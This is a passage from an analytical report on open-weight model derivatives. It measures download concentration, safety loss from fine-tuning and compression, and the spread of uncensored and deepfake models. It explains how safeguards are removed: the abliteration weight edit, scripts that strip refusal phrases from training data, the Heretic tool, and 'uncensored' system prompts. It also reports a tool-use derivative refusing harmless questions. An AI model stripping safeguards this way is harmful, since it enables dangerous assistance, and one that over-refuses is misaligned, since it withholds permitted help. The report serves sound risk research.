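For text generators, the best figures are on developers and model sizes. Among the 50 most downloaded sources, Bourdois looked separately at models with more than a billion weights, most of which generate text. Meta had 23.2% of downloads in this group and Alibaba 20%. Two repackagers, Maziyar Panahi and an account called TheBloke, together had 15.6%, more than Google and Mistral combined. Downloads can also be concentrated in a few models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that in one December, five small and medium-sized Qwen3 models had more downloads than all the models it tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined.

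Longpre and colleagues provide the closest available data on derivatives. Their annotators recorded how each of their 2,875 popular models was made. In 2025, quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads within this group, up from 1.1% in 2023. Models made with the kind of fine-tuning that produces adapters accounted for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%. A model can belong to more than one of these categories, so the shares don't add up to a total for derivatives. The data also include image models, and cover only models popular enough to have entered a weekly top 200.

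Still, some derivatives are among the most downloaded models. Four of the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025 are, judging by their names, converted or compressed copies. Two of those four are small chat models, one from Llama and one from Qwen. Bourdois mentions that TheBloke still had the third most downloaded language model on the hub, despite having published nothing since 2024. TheBloke's most successful upload is a compressed copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

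This doesn't provide an exponent or the share of the top 100. Longpre and colleagues have released their download data, and someone could combine it with the hub's records of which model was derived from which. The result would have gaps, because those records are often incomplete, especially for older models, as Bourdois found, and there is no reason to assume the missing derivatives are the safest ones.

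Safeguard-removed derivatives are easier to find because of their labels, and some of them have large download counts of their own.

### Three layers: repositories, repackagers and families

The analysis so far has treated each repository separately. Grouping repositories by the account that published them changes the results considerably, because some accounts publish thousands.

LM Studio is an application for running models on one's own computer, and the account lmstudio-community supplies compressed copies of models for its users to download. In Longpre and colleagues' data, this account had 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek's (9.6%) and Qwen's (4.6%) own pages combined. Two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4% and 2.6%. Together, the three accounted for almost a quarter of the downloads of new models, though they had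 trained few or none of those models from scratch.

The accounts that supply models for many people's laptops lead the ranking when each person is counted once a day, but look minor in public download figures. In Bourdois's ranking by public lifetime downloads, LM Studio comes only 35th, even though Bourdois included another large repackager, bartowski, under the same heading. AI World suggests this is partly because LM Studio users need to download a model only once and can then keep using it in the application, so there are few repeat requests to count. Bourdois also counted downloads from all years, which favours older models.

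A repackager's users are spread over many repositories. If lmstudio-community offers 2,000 compressed models, the account may rank first in total downloads even though each model ranks low. A list of the 100 most downloaded repositories could miss most of these models. But one account tends to compress all its models with the same few recipes, so a fault in one recipe could affect many of them at once.

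Concentration is extreme at the level of the model family, the widest unit, at least when measured by how many derivatives people make. By one count, 52 of 4,121 base models (1.3%) account for 80% of all fine-tunes.

Qwen has the largest family among developers, but its size depends on the definition:

| When | Derivatives of Qwen models | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Over 113,000, or over 200,000 with every model tagged "Qwen" | Hugging Face |
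| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research |
| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Alibaba |
| End of November 2026 | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, as reported by 凤凰网科技 |

Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August, according to Constellation Research, and the ratio it quotes implies about 58,000 for Meta's. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Alibaba gave its own, much higher figure but did not explain how it had counted. Qwen has the most derivatives by every definition, but a rule covering "all Qwen derivatives" would apply to twice as many models under one definition as under another.

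These numbers also don't measure how much people use the Qwen family. If downloads are distributed among Qwen's derivatives as they are among the hub's models in general, about 145,000 of the 170,000 derivatives have fewer than 200 downloads.

Longpre and colleagues measure a family's use by crediting each download of a derivative to its original ancestor, which they find by following the recorded parent links up to a model with no known parent. A download of the nurse's compressed Larch-Med would count towards Larch, the parent of Larch-Med, and so towards Larch's developer. If a merge lists two parents, only the first gets the credit. If a derivative's maker named no parent, its downloads are counted as its own, as if it were an original model.

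This method is suited to measuring how far a developer's choices reach, but not to finding unsafe derivatives, because it counts Larch-Med's users as Larch's. A chart drawn this way could show nearly everyone on a hub using a well-tested base model, even if all of those people were running derivatives that no one had tested. Longpre and colleagues use the method for only some of their results, so a reader who wants a figure for derivatives has to check whether that result uses it.

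### What people actually run: the Ollama scan

Scanning the internet for machines that run open models offers a partial check on download counts. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a firm that maps internet-connected devices, published such a study in 2026. They looked for Ollama, a program that runs open models on a person's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but users can open it to other machines. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, a stranger can then list the models installed on the computer.

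Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such hosts and recorded 7.23 million observations, each a scan that found a host online. About 23,000 of the hosts, or 13%, produced 76% of the observations. These hosts were seen about 240 times each on average, compared with 11 times for the rest.

This concentration is of a different kind from the hub's. A minority of machines stay online for a long time, while most come and go. The scan doesn't measure how many questions each machine answers, so an idle server left running would count as much as one in use all day. Most of the use probably happens on the persistent hosts, but the scan can't confirm this.

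The scan is more useful for showing which models the hosts had installed. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three leading families throughout, and their order stayed the same. All three consist mainly of models that generate text, so the models on exposed hosts match the family counts much better than the top of the download ranking, which includes embedding models and classifiers. A large proportion of hosts also used the same 4-bit compression format, Q4_K_M. People therefore often run compressed copies rather than the files that Meta, Alibaba or Google first released, even when the copies carry the original name.

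The researchers also found 201 hosts, about one in 870, with "uncensored" system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell the model to ignore its restrictions. This count is a lower limit on the use of such prompts, and it doesn't measure the share of derivatives with safeguards removed. A model whose maker has already trained the refusals out of it doesn't need the instruction, and a person can give the instruction to an ordinary Llama.

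Exposed machines are also an unusual sample. The scan misses laptops behind home routers, properly protected servers such as a hospital's, and anyone using LM Studio or vLLM instead of Ollama. It finds people who were careless and people who wanted to share their machine, and either group may choose different models from everyone else. The scan may also have counted one home computer as several if the internet provider changed its address, which would exaggerate the number of short-lived hosts. Even so, the agreement on model families is somewhat useful as evidence, because the scan has none of the download counter's faults.

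### Use that leaves no trace

Some heavily used derivatives never appear on a hub. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, based its Composer model on a large Chinese open-weight model, according to Interconnects. Composer has many users but no public download count, because customers use it through Cursor's product. The clinic firm could do the same with Larch-Med and sell access from its own servers. Download rankings leave out these private fine-tunes, which may be among the most used derivatives.

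Download counts can also misrepresent how much people use models that are on the hub. A hosting company might download a derivative once and answer ten million questions with it, but that adds no more to the count than a student who downloads the model, tries it for five minutes and deletes it. Friedman likewise points out that computing costs can differ enormously between two models with equal download counts.

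Services that pass users' requests on to many different models could in principle fill this gap, since they count actual requests. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter, the best known of these services, but decided against using it. It covers a limited range of models and users, and its figures lean towards models that are hard to access elsewhere, so a derivative that runs well on a laptop is unlikely to show up there.

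Bourdois notes that Hugging Face isn't accessible in China, so its download counts also miss most downloads by Chinese users, even though the largest model families are Chinese. They leave out copies that people in any country share by other routes, such as mirror sites or memory sticks.

Hugging Face sells its largest customers a log that is more detailed than download counts. It records every request for the models a customer has published, so the customer can separate real downloads from mere checks and estimate how many different people made them. Larch's developer could buy such a log and learn a good deal about who downloads Larch. But only the clinic firm could get the log for Larch-Med, and only the hobbyist could get the one for the compressed copy, and the hobbyist is unlikely to have an enterprise contract. Only Hugging Face could combine the records for all three models.

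## How much safety do ordinary derivatives lose, and are popular ones any better?

Download counts show roughly which derivatives people use, but not how safely those derivatives behave. Researchers have known since 2023 that the maker of a derivative can accidentally weaken the original model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own servers. They gave the resulting models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score how harmful each answer was. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on widely used, harmless data sets of everyday instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened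 refusals, though less.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Part of the reason seems to be that most refusals are stock phrases. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among answers to the ordinary ones appeared in only about 1%. The researchers then trained one model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Both learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. A stock refusal thus seems to be a learned phrase that has little connection to the content of the request and that later training can easily overwrite.

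Refusals tailored to each request survive further training only somewhat better than other kinds, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In a test on Mistral-7B, a model that had learned tailored refusals gave harmful answers to 11% of dangerous prompts, and to 70% after more training on harmless data. Models given six other kinds of safety training ended between 73% and 87%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked at what happens to the weights during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and took the difference between its weights and the original weights, θ₀, as a "danger direction", V. They then fine-tuned another copy on harmless data and measured how far its weights had moved in that direction after t training steps:

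p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, p rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A model can apparently go through some harmless training with little loss of safety, then lose most of its safety with a little more. If the clinic firm tested Larch-Med halfway through training and found nothing wrong, the finished model might still fail.

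The choice of training data also matters, in ways that a filter for harmful content would miss. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training, after which its rate of harmful answers was 3%. Fine-tuning on 52,000 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 32%. Fine-tuning instead on just 100 harmless requests for lists raised it to 70%, compared with 64% for 100 openly harmful examples.

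Their explanation is that safety training wears off faster when the fine-tuning data resemble the safety data. To test this, they selected 5,000 safety examples that resembled Alpaca and 5,000 that did not. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers was 45% with the similar examples and 40% with the dissimilar ones. Resemblance therefore makes some difference, but much less than whether the model was fine-tuned at all.

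### How much safety is lost in controlled experiments

The largest controlled experiment, reported in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), found hardly any average loss of safety. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues trained adapters for four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each, using harmless conversations from data sets that others had already cleaned. They tested the 235 usable variants on the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

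The average combines training methods that affected safety differently. LoRA and IA³, which add small sets of weights inside the network, mostly preserved or improved safety. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which learn an invisible addition to the user's prompt, reduced it more often. But these two probably matter little in practice. Taraghi and colleagues also collected almost 50,000 adapter configurations from Hugging Face, of which 96% used LoRA and about 2% used Prompt-Tuning or P-Tuning.

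Results also depended on the base model. Only Google's Gemma-7B lost a statistically significant amount of safety on average. Mistral-7B's variants differed the most from one another in safety, but Mistral-7B was also the least safe to begin with. Before fine-tuning, it gave safe answers to only 55% of the instructions, compared with 94% for Llama-3-8B.

Narrower training seems to do more damage. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five chat models on 9,000 examples of a single simple task, such as sorting news articles by topic. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, complied with 22% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, before it was trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and with 37% afterward. But Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers on another test fell from 41% to 36%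 after training on yes-or-no questions.

Some of this variation may be noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores can shift surprisingly far after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a small difference between two single runs may mean nothing.

### Compression

Compression could make a model less safe even if fine-tuning had done no harm. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested compressed copies of six models with up to about seven billion weights. In GGUF, the format the nurse's laptop would probably use, copies with five or more bits per weight refused harmful requests almost as often as the originals, with refusal rates changing by less than three percentage points. The same was true of Q4_K_M, the 4-bit variant that many exposed Ollama hosts had installed,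 although one of its six copies failed the study's wider checks. At two bits per weight, refusal rates changed by as much as 16 percentage points.

AWQ and GPTQ, two other ways of compressing a model to 4 bits, did far worse. Seven of the eleven copies made with them refused between 12 and 68 points less often than the original, even though the quality of their ordinary answers either improved or fell by less than two points. Refusals fell most in the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored eight points higher than the original on one measure of quality.

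The label "4-bit" is therefore not enough to judge how safe a copy is. Even the quantization method is only a rough guide, since Mistral-7B lost 12 points with GPTQ and Phi-2 lost 55. A repackager who has tested a method on one model can't assume it is safe for another.

Compression can also make a model refuse more often, as *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes, and it can change behaviour other than refusals. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models compressed to three bits gave biased answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions they had answered without bias before compression.

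### An audit of published derivatives

In all these experiments, the researchers made the derivatives themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivatives that other people had published. The two work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and they wanted to know what a company risks when it downloads somebody else's fine-tune. (They also built a patch that restores some of the lost safety.)

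Starting in January 2026, they collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four base models with one to two billion weights. They kept those whose model cards mentioned certain terms about training or safety, used a language model to check what each card documented, and picked a varied set by hand, mostly from the better-documented models. For the main sample, they compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Qwen3-1.7B. They added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, for a total of twenty comparisons.

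The sample is small and not random. The selection procedure excluded the many models that have no card, and Han and Takahashi deliberately included some models whose makers had trained them on harmful conversations or tried to remove their refusals.

The tests came from 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, about 40% of which counted towards the scores. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into four groups, which they call axes. Safety covers refusing harmful requests, and cyber covers refusing to help with hacking. The excessive refusal axis measures whether a model answers innocent questions that merely sound dangerous, and the general axis measures knowledge and reasoning. On a safety benchmark, the score is

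S = 100 × (1 − share of harmful requests the model complied with)

The safety axis is the plain average of five such benchmarks. A derivative's loss is the original model's score minus its own, so a negative loss means the derivative did better.

| Original model | Models compared with it | Mean safety loss | Range | Mean loss on excessive refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8 | 4.9 | −6.2 to 17.5 | −2.6 |
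| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | −18.5 to 13.5 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | −1.4 | −11.9 to 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.4 | 3.5 |

The mean safety loss over all twenty comparisons is about two points. The eight models fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B lost 4.9 points on average, but this overstates the typical loss because two of them lost 17.5 and 14.2 points, while the other six lost about 1.3 on average.

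The model that lost 17.5 points is the pre-trained model from which Meta made the chat model, so it isn't a derivative of the chat model and never had its training in refusal. The other, an adapter called Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 points although its maker used a data set about content safety, and the explanation may be similar. In the layer that Han and Takahashi compared, its weights differ from the chat model's by 18.3%, the same as the pre-trained model's. Its maker therefore probably started from the pre-trained model, in which case the adapter had few refusals to lose. The starting model doesn't fully explain the loss, however, because a coding model with the same 18.3% difference lost only three points. None of this makes Aegis-SFT-DPO safer to use, but it does make the adapter's loss weak evidence that fine-tuning destroys safety.

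Seven of the twenty models scored higher on safety than the model they were compared with. One, built by Nvidia to detect unsafe content, gained 11.9 points. A version of Qwen3-1.7B for operating software tools gained the most, 18.5 points, but it lost 29.7 points on excessive refusal. When the researchers asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied that it couldn't provide that information. All four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B refused more harmless requests than the original did. A model can score well on safety by refusing a great deal, so the family's lack of an average safety loss is less reassuring than it sounds.

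Outside the Llama-3.2-1B group, the two largest losses, 13.5 and 13.3 points, are both in coding models. This may be a coincidence. Taraghi and colleagues trained 96 variants on programming tasks and found no significant difference in safety between them and comparable variants trained on conversation.

The scores are also rough. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22% of the roughly 276,000 judged answers that Han and Takahashi checked. Every model also received the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Someone running a model at home may not supply one, so losses in ordinary use could be larger. A version of Llama-3.2-1B whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal worked badly or the tests are poor at detecting such a change. If the tests are poor, small measured losses elsewhere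 in the audit don't show that those models lost little safety.

### What an average can hide

A small average loss can include a serious one. Suppose Larch-Med refuses everything Larch refuses except twenty questions about nerve agents in HarmBench, which has 320 requests and is one of the audit's five safety benchmarks. Its HarmBench score falls by 20/320, or 6.25 points, and its safety score falls by a fifth of that, or 1.25 points, equal to the average loss of the six milder models in the Llama-3.2-1B group. The score would be the same if the twenty requests were for insulting poems instead.

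Gains in one area can also cancel out losses in another. Taraghi and colleagues found significant changes in five of eleven categories of harm. On average, their variants became safer when asked for malware but less safe on child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy. In the audit, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful conversations gained 3.3 points on the safety axis and lost 22.4 on the cyber axis, so a company that checked only the safety axis would have approved it.

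However, a large safety loss in a very small model may matter little. The judges recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, not whether its answer was correct. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 16.9 out of 100 on general ability, and it and the eight models compared with it all failed to pick the right answer to 5.04 divided by 0.7 from four options. If such a model gave instructions for making a nerve agent, they would probably not work. The derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B are much more relevant to access-driven harm, since the original scored 51.4 on general ability. The four derivatives had a mean safety loss of 2.3 points, and the makers of two of them had tried to weaken the model's refusals.

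Use-driven harm requires much less ability. A wrong answer about a lethal dose can hurt a person in distress as badly as a right one, and even a model that fails at basic arithmetic can encourage someone to harm themselves.

### Are popular derivatives any safer?

There are good reasons to expect popular derivatives to be safer than obscure ones, in which case most accidental losses of safety would affect few people. A derivative with a million downloads has more users who might notice and report a bad answer, and its maker is more likely to be a company with staff to test it and a reputation to protect. The GGUF copies that many home users download also seem to lose little safety at four bits or more.

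But people may also prefer models that refuse less. Users notice when a model refuses their questions, but they won't notice that it answers dangerous ones if they never ask any. A clinic choosing between two medical fine-tunes would probably try both on ordinary medical questions. A cautious model might decline a few of these, and the clinic would pick the other one. If many users choose this way, less safe derivatives will rise in the rankings even though nobody wanted an unsafe model.

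A third possibility is that popularity and safety are almost unrelated, because users can't see how much safety a derivative has lost. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies wrote as well as the originals but refused far less often. Model cards don't help much either. Han and Takahashi found that the safety notes on the cards were a poor guide to the scores.

Popularity is a poor guide even to qualities that users can see. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 models and found that the more popular ones did not consistently perform better. Whether popular models are better may also depend on how popularity is measured. Across the 66,909 models in *Learning From the Best* (2026), rankings by downloads and by likes had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

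No published study appears to compare the safety scores of derivatives with their downloads. Popularity is only weakly linked to performance, which makes a strong link with safety seem somewhat unlikely. But performance is an imperfect guide here, because nearly all users want more of it, while many want fewer refusals. Without direct measurements, we can't assume that popular derivatives are either safer or less safe than others.

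Han and Takahashi's twenty comparisons can't settle the question. They chose the models for documentation and variety, and with only twenty, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 would be hard to tell from chance. A better study would draw one random group from the popular derivatives and another from the obscure ones, then test each derivative against its parent. The safety losses in the audit have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. If losses vary as much among derivatives in general, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the groups requires

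n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8.7² / 3² ≈ 130

derivatives in each group. That is 260 in total, or thirteen times as many as in the audit. Most of the testing could run automatically, but someone would have to establish each derivative's real parent, because a wrong comparison can look like a loss of safety.

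## How widely used are derivatives whose safeguards were removed on purpose?

People who remove a model's safeguards on purpose usually advertise it, so their models are easier to count than those that lost safety by accident, which only testing reveals. Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In July 2026 it held more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). That is about one in 450 of its nearly three million models.

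These label counts are probably too low. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) searched Hugging Face with dozens of terms in English, Chinese and Japanese and found 12,182 models with safeguards removed on purpose from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were originals, 8,164 were compressed copies and 547 were merges. Even this larger count is only about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face. GPT-5 sorted the models, and nobody measured its error rate.

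### From specialist work to a single command

Abliteration grew out of research that Andrew Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. To abliterate Larch, someone would run it on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the numbers that pass between its layers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, in which Larch's internal state tends to move when it refuses. The person scales r to length 1 and then edits every weight matrix W that writes to this internal state:

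W′ = W − r rᵀW

This subtracts the part of W's output that points along r. The edited model can hardly represent a refusal, but it often keeps most of its other abilities. The method requires no further training.

Makers of "uncensored" models can also use fine-tuning, often on conversations with the refusals removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found eight scripts for preparing such data. Together, the scripts search for 227 stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", and delete the conversations that contain them.

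Until late 2025, abliterating a model took some knowledge of its internals. Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, reduced the job to one command. Garcia and colleagues found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Makers published about 89 originals a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so the number made by other methods must also have grown, to roughly 155 a month.

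### Do these models really stop refusing?

An "uncensored" label doesn't prove that a model's safeguards were successfully removed. One model with that label in Han and Takahashi's audit lost only 1.9 points of safety. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) collected 8,608 repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "roleplay", and tested 20 of the models along with five unmodified ones. Each model received 50 prompts, including requests for instructions for making methamphetamine and a script for defrauding elderly people. GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and its judgments matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of the 300 answers that both had judged.

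On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as one with 70 billion.

Sokhansanj didn't test the parents of most of the modified models, so this is not quite a before-and-after comparison. One unmodified model, a DeepSeek fine-tune of Qwen, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. More than a quarter of the requests tested compliance with Chinese rules, and some of them, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence, would be harmless in most countries. The result for plainly harmful instructions is more worrying, because compliance rose from almost nothing to over 75%.

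Lin and colleagues directly compared models with their parents on 55 harmful requests. Twelve abliterated models answered 68% of the requests on average, while the models they came from answered 13%. Twelve compressed copies of uncensored models answered 68%, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions. Repackaging uncensored models this way therefore leaves their willingness to answer harmful requests almost unchanged.

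### Finding uncensored models by their relatives

Some makers don't label their models as uncensored. The page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it lists a training data set known to contain harmful content. Lin and colleagues used such links to look for uncensored models. They gathered 17,104 language models and 1,309 data sets from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and linked each one to the sources its maker had derived it from.

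They then turned the text of each page into a list of numbers, h. For every model or data set v, a neural network computed a new list from those of its neighbours u:

h′ᵥ = sum over all neighbours u of (αᵥᵤ · W · hᵤ)

W is a matrix that the network learns in training, and αᵥᵤ is the weight the network gives neighbour u when classifying v. The network can therefore classify a model with an uninformative page mainly from that model's relatives.

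The researchers trained the network on 1,218 models described as uncensored, 1,218 whose descriptions mentioned safety training, and 171 labelled data sets. On labelled models held back from training, the network was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search. The network classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

To check this result, the team put the 55 harmful requests to 84 of these models and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, the 84 answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 models that the network had classified as censored. The team chose the 84 by drawing twelve models made by each of four methods, 48 in all, and adding the models from which those 48 descended, so they were not a simple random sample. The check is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate for all 11,598.

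### How many downloads do they have?

Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with over a million downloads each. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. This looks like a very large audience for models without safeguards, but the ten most downloaded models have almost half of the total, and none of them is a safeguard-removed derivative:

| Among the ten most downloaded | Lifetime downloads | What they are |
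|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 20.0 million | Pre-trained model from the French company Mistral |
| Two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.6 million | Mistral's own chat models |
| GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo | 30.1 million | Pre-trained models from the research group EleutherAI |
| Zephyr, Pygmalion and StarChat | 12.5 million | Fine-tunes of models that had no safety training |

Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether somebody removed them or its developer never added any. This definition makes sense for studying crime, since sellers of the hacking chatbot WormGPT claimed to run it on GPT-J, which was released without safeguards. But it also covers Mistral-7B-v0.1, which most people probably download to fine-tune themselves or to run automated tests, so the model's 20 million downloads are almost no evidence of demand for models that don't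 refuse.

Without these ten, about 94 million downloads remain. The paper doesn't name the other 15 models with over a million downloads, but each must have fewer than StarChat's 2.6 million. If none of those 15 is a safeguard-removed derivative, the remaining 11,573 models have between 56 and 79 million downloads, an average of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 each.

This is fairly close to Sokhansanj's figure, although the two studies found their models in different ways. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads up to 9 September 2025, apparently over each model's lifetime. Figures were missing for 837 of the 8,608 repositories, and the rest averaged about 5,500 downloads each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular chat model, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, nearly as many as all of those repositories combined.

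### What share of text-model downloads is that?

Public lifetime counts allow a rough estimate of these models' share of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives 325.4 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models and 323.7 million for Meta's Llama models from November 2023 to September 2025. If the hub's only text models were these two families and Sokhansanj's models, Sokhansanj's would have about 6% of downloads, or 7% if the repositories with missing figures were as popular as the rest. The true share must be lower, because this estimate leaves out every other developer and every ordinary derivative.

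The share is much smaller when measured against the whole hub. Bourdois's public count, taken three weeks after Sokhansanj's, was 45.4 billion downloads, and the 43.1 million downloads of safeguard-removed derivatives are only 0.1% of that. But chatbot-style language models had only 9.5% of downloads among the 50 most downloaded publishers. If that held for the whole hub, safeguard-removed derivatives would have about 1% of text-model downloads. Their share of text-model downloads in public counts is therefore probably between 1% and 7%.

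(The count by Longpre and colleagues can't serve as the total here, because it leaves out the repeat requests that Sokhansanj's figures include.)

These models' share of users could be higher than their share of downloads, because automated tests inflate the download counts of standard models, and few companies are likely to use an "abliterated" model in these tests.

### Is use concentrated within this group too?

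Downloads of these models are concentrated among a few of the accounts that publish them. Sokhansanj found 1,303 such accounts, of which the top five had 60.6% of downloads and the top twenty had 85.8%. (The abstract gives 60.6% as the share of the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts, so this looks like a slip.) One repackager, mradermacher, had 21.5% of downloads across 1,593 repositories.

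The top twenty accounts received 86% of downloads, but these were spread across 4,647 repositories, with an average of about 8,000 downloads each. The remaining 3,961 repositories averaged about 1,500. Someone who wanted to examine the models behind that 86% could start with twenty accounts but would still have thousands of models to check.

Garcia and colleagues found a similar split between makers and repackagers. Of at least 1,055 accounts that had removed safeguards themselves, 61% had published only one such model. Three repackagers, who mostly copied other people's work, had produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, RichardErkhov, had more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which only 364 were compressed copies of uncensored ones. One maker, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, from which other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies.

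It is unclear what share of downloads are of compressed copies. Sokhansanj puts it at only 10.1% and concludes that users prefer models at full precision. But mradermacher, the largest producer of compressed copies in Garcia and colleagues' data, alone has more than twice that share. Sokhansanj relied on page labels to identify compressed copies, so he probably missed many of them.

Downloads also vary widely between individual models. In June 2026, a listing on Hugging Face showed 437,000 monthly downloads for one uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4, 61,900 for an uncensored Qwen model and 5,070 for another Gemma 4 derivative. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a community comparison, covers many altered versions of one small Gemma 4 model. The most popular version had 36 times as many downloads as the runner-up, although its maker's edits had damaged it the most. Its score on a test of school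 mathematics had fallen by 20.9 percentage points, and it complied with only 72% of harmful requests. The comparison attributes its popularity to a well-known promoter and to the claim that an AI agent had built it.

No one seems to have published a full ranking of safeguard-removed derivatives by downloads, so the top 100's share of downloads is unknown. The available figures suggest that downloads are concentrated in a few models, and that these are not necessarily the most capable or the least likely to refuse.

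### Image models that depict real people

Deepfake image models show the opposite pattern. Their makers fine-tune an image generator on photographs of one person so that it can produce realistic new pictures of them, often sexual and made without consent. The fine-tuning usually doesn't remove a refusal, but it gets around another safeguard, the difficulty of depicting a particular stranger convincingly.

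In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models, up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million lifetime downloads. About 80% were adapters. According to tutorials and model descriptions, making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

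The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models had 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6% of the total, and the other 34,339 averaged about 390 each. In the ranking formula, this share corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6, which means that downloads fall very slowly with rank, though an exponent worked out from a single point is only a rough description. Publishing is also less concentrated than it is for uncensored text models. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had published one model, and the most active had published 975, less than 3% of the models.

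Use is probably spread across many models because each one depicts a different person. Someone who wants fake pictures of an acquaintance has no use for even the most popular model of a film star. The harm is spread out too, since a woman whose former partner makes and shares a model of her suffers even if only ten people download it. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

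Hugging Face had far fewer of these models. Among variants of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake models there, with about 78,000 downloads in a month. This monthly figure can't be added to Civitai's lifetime total. Models openly meant for sexual images, mostly not of identifiable people, had about 700,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face.

### Use that Hugging Face doesn't count

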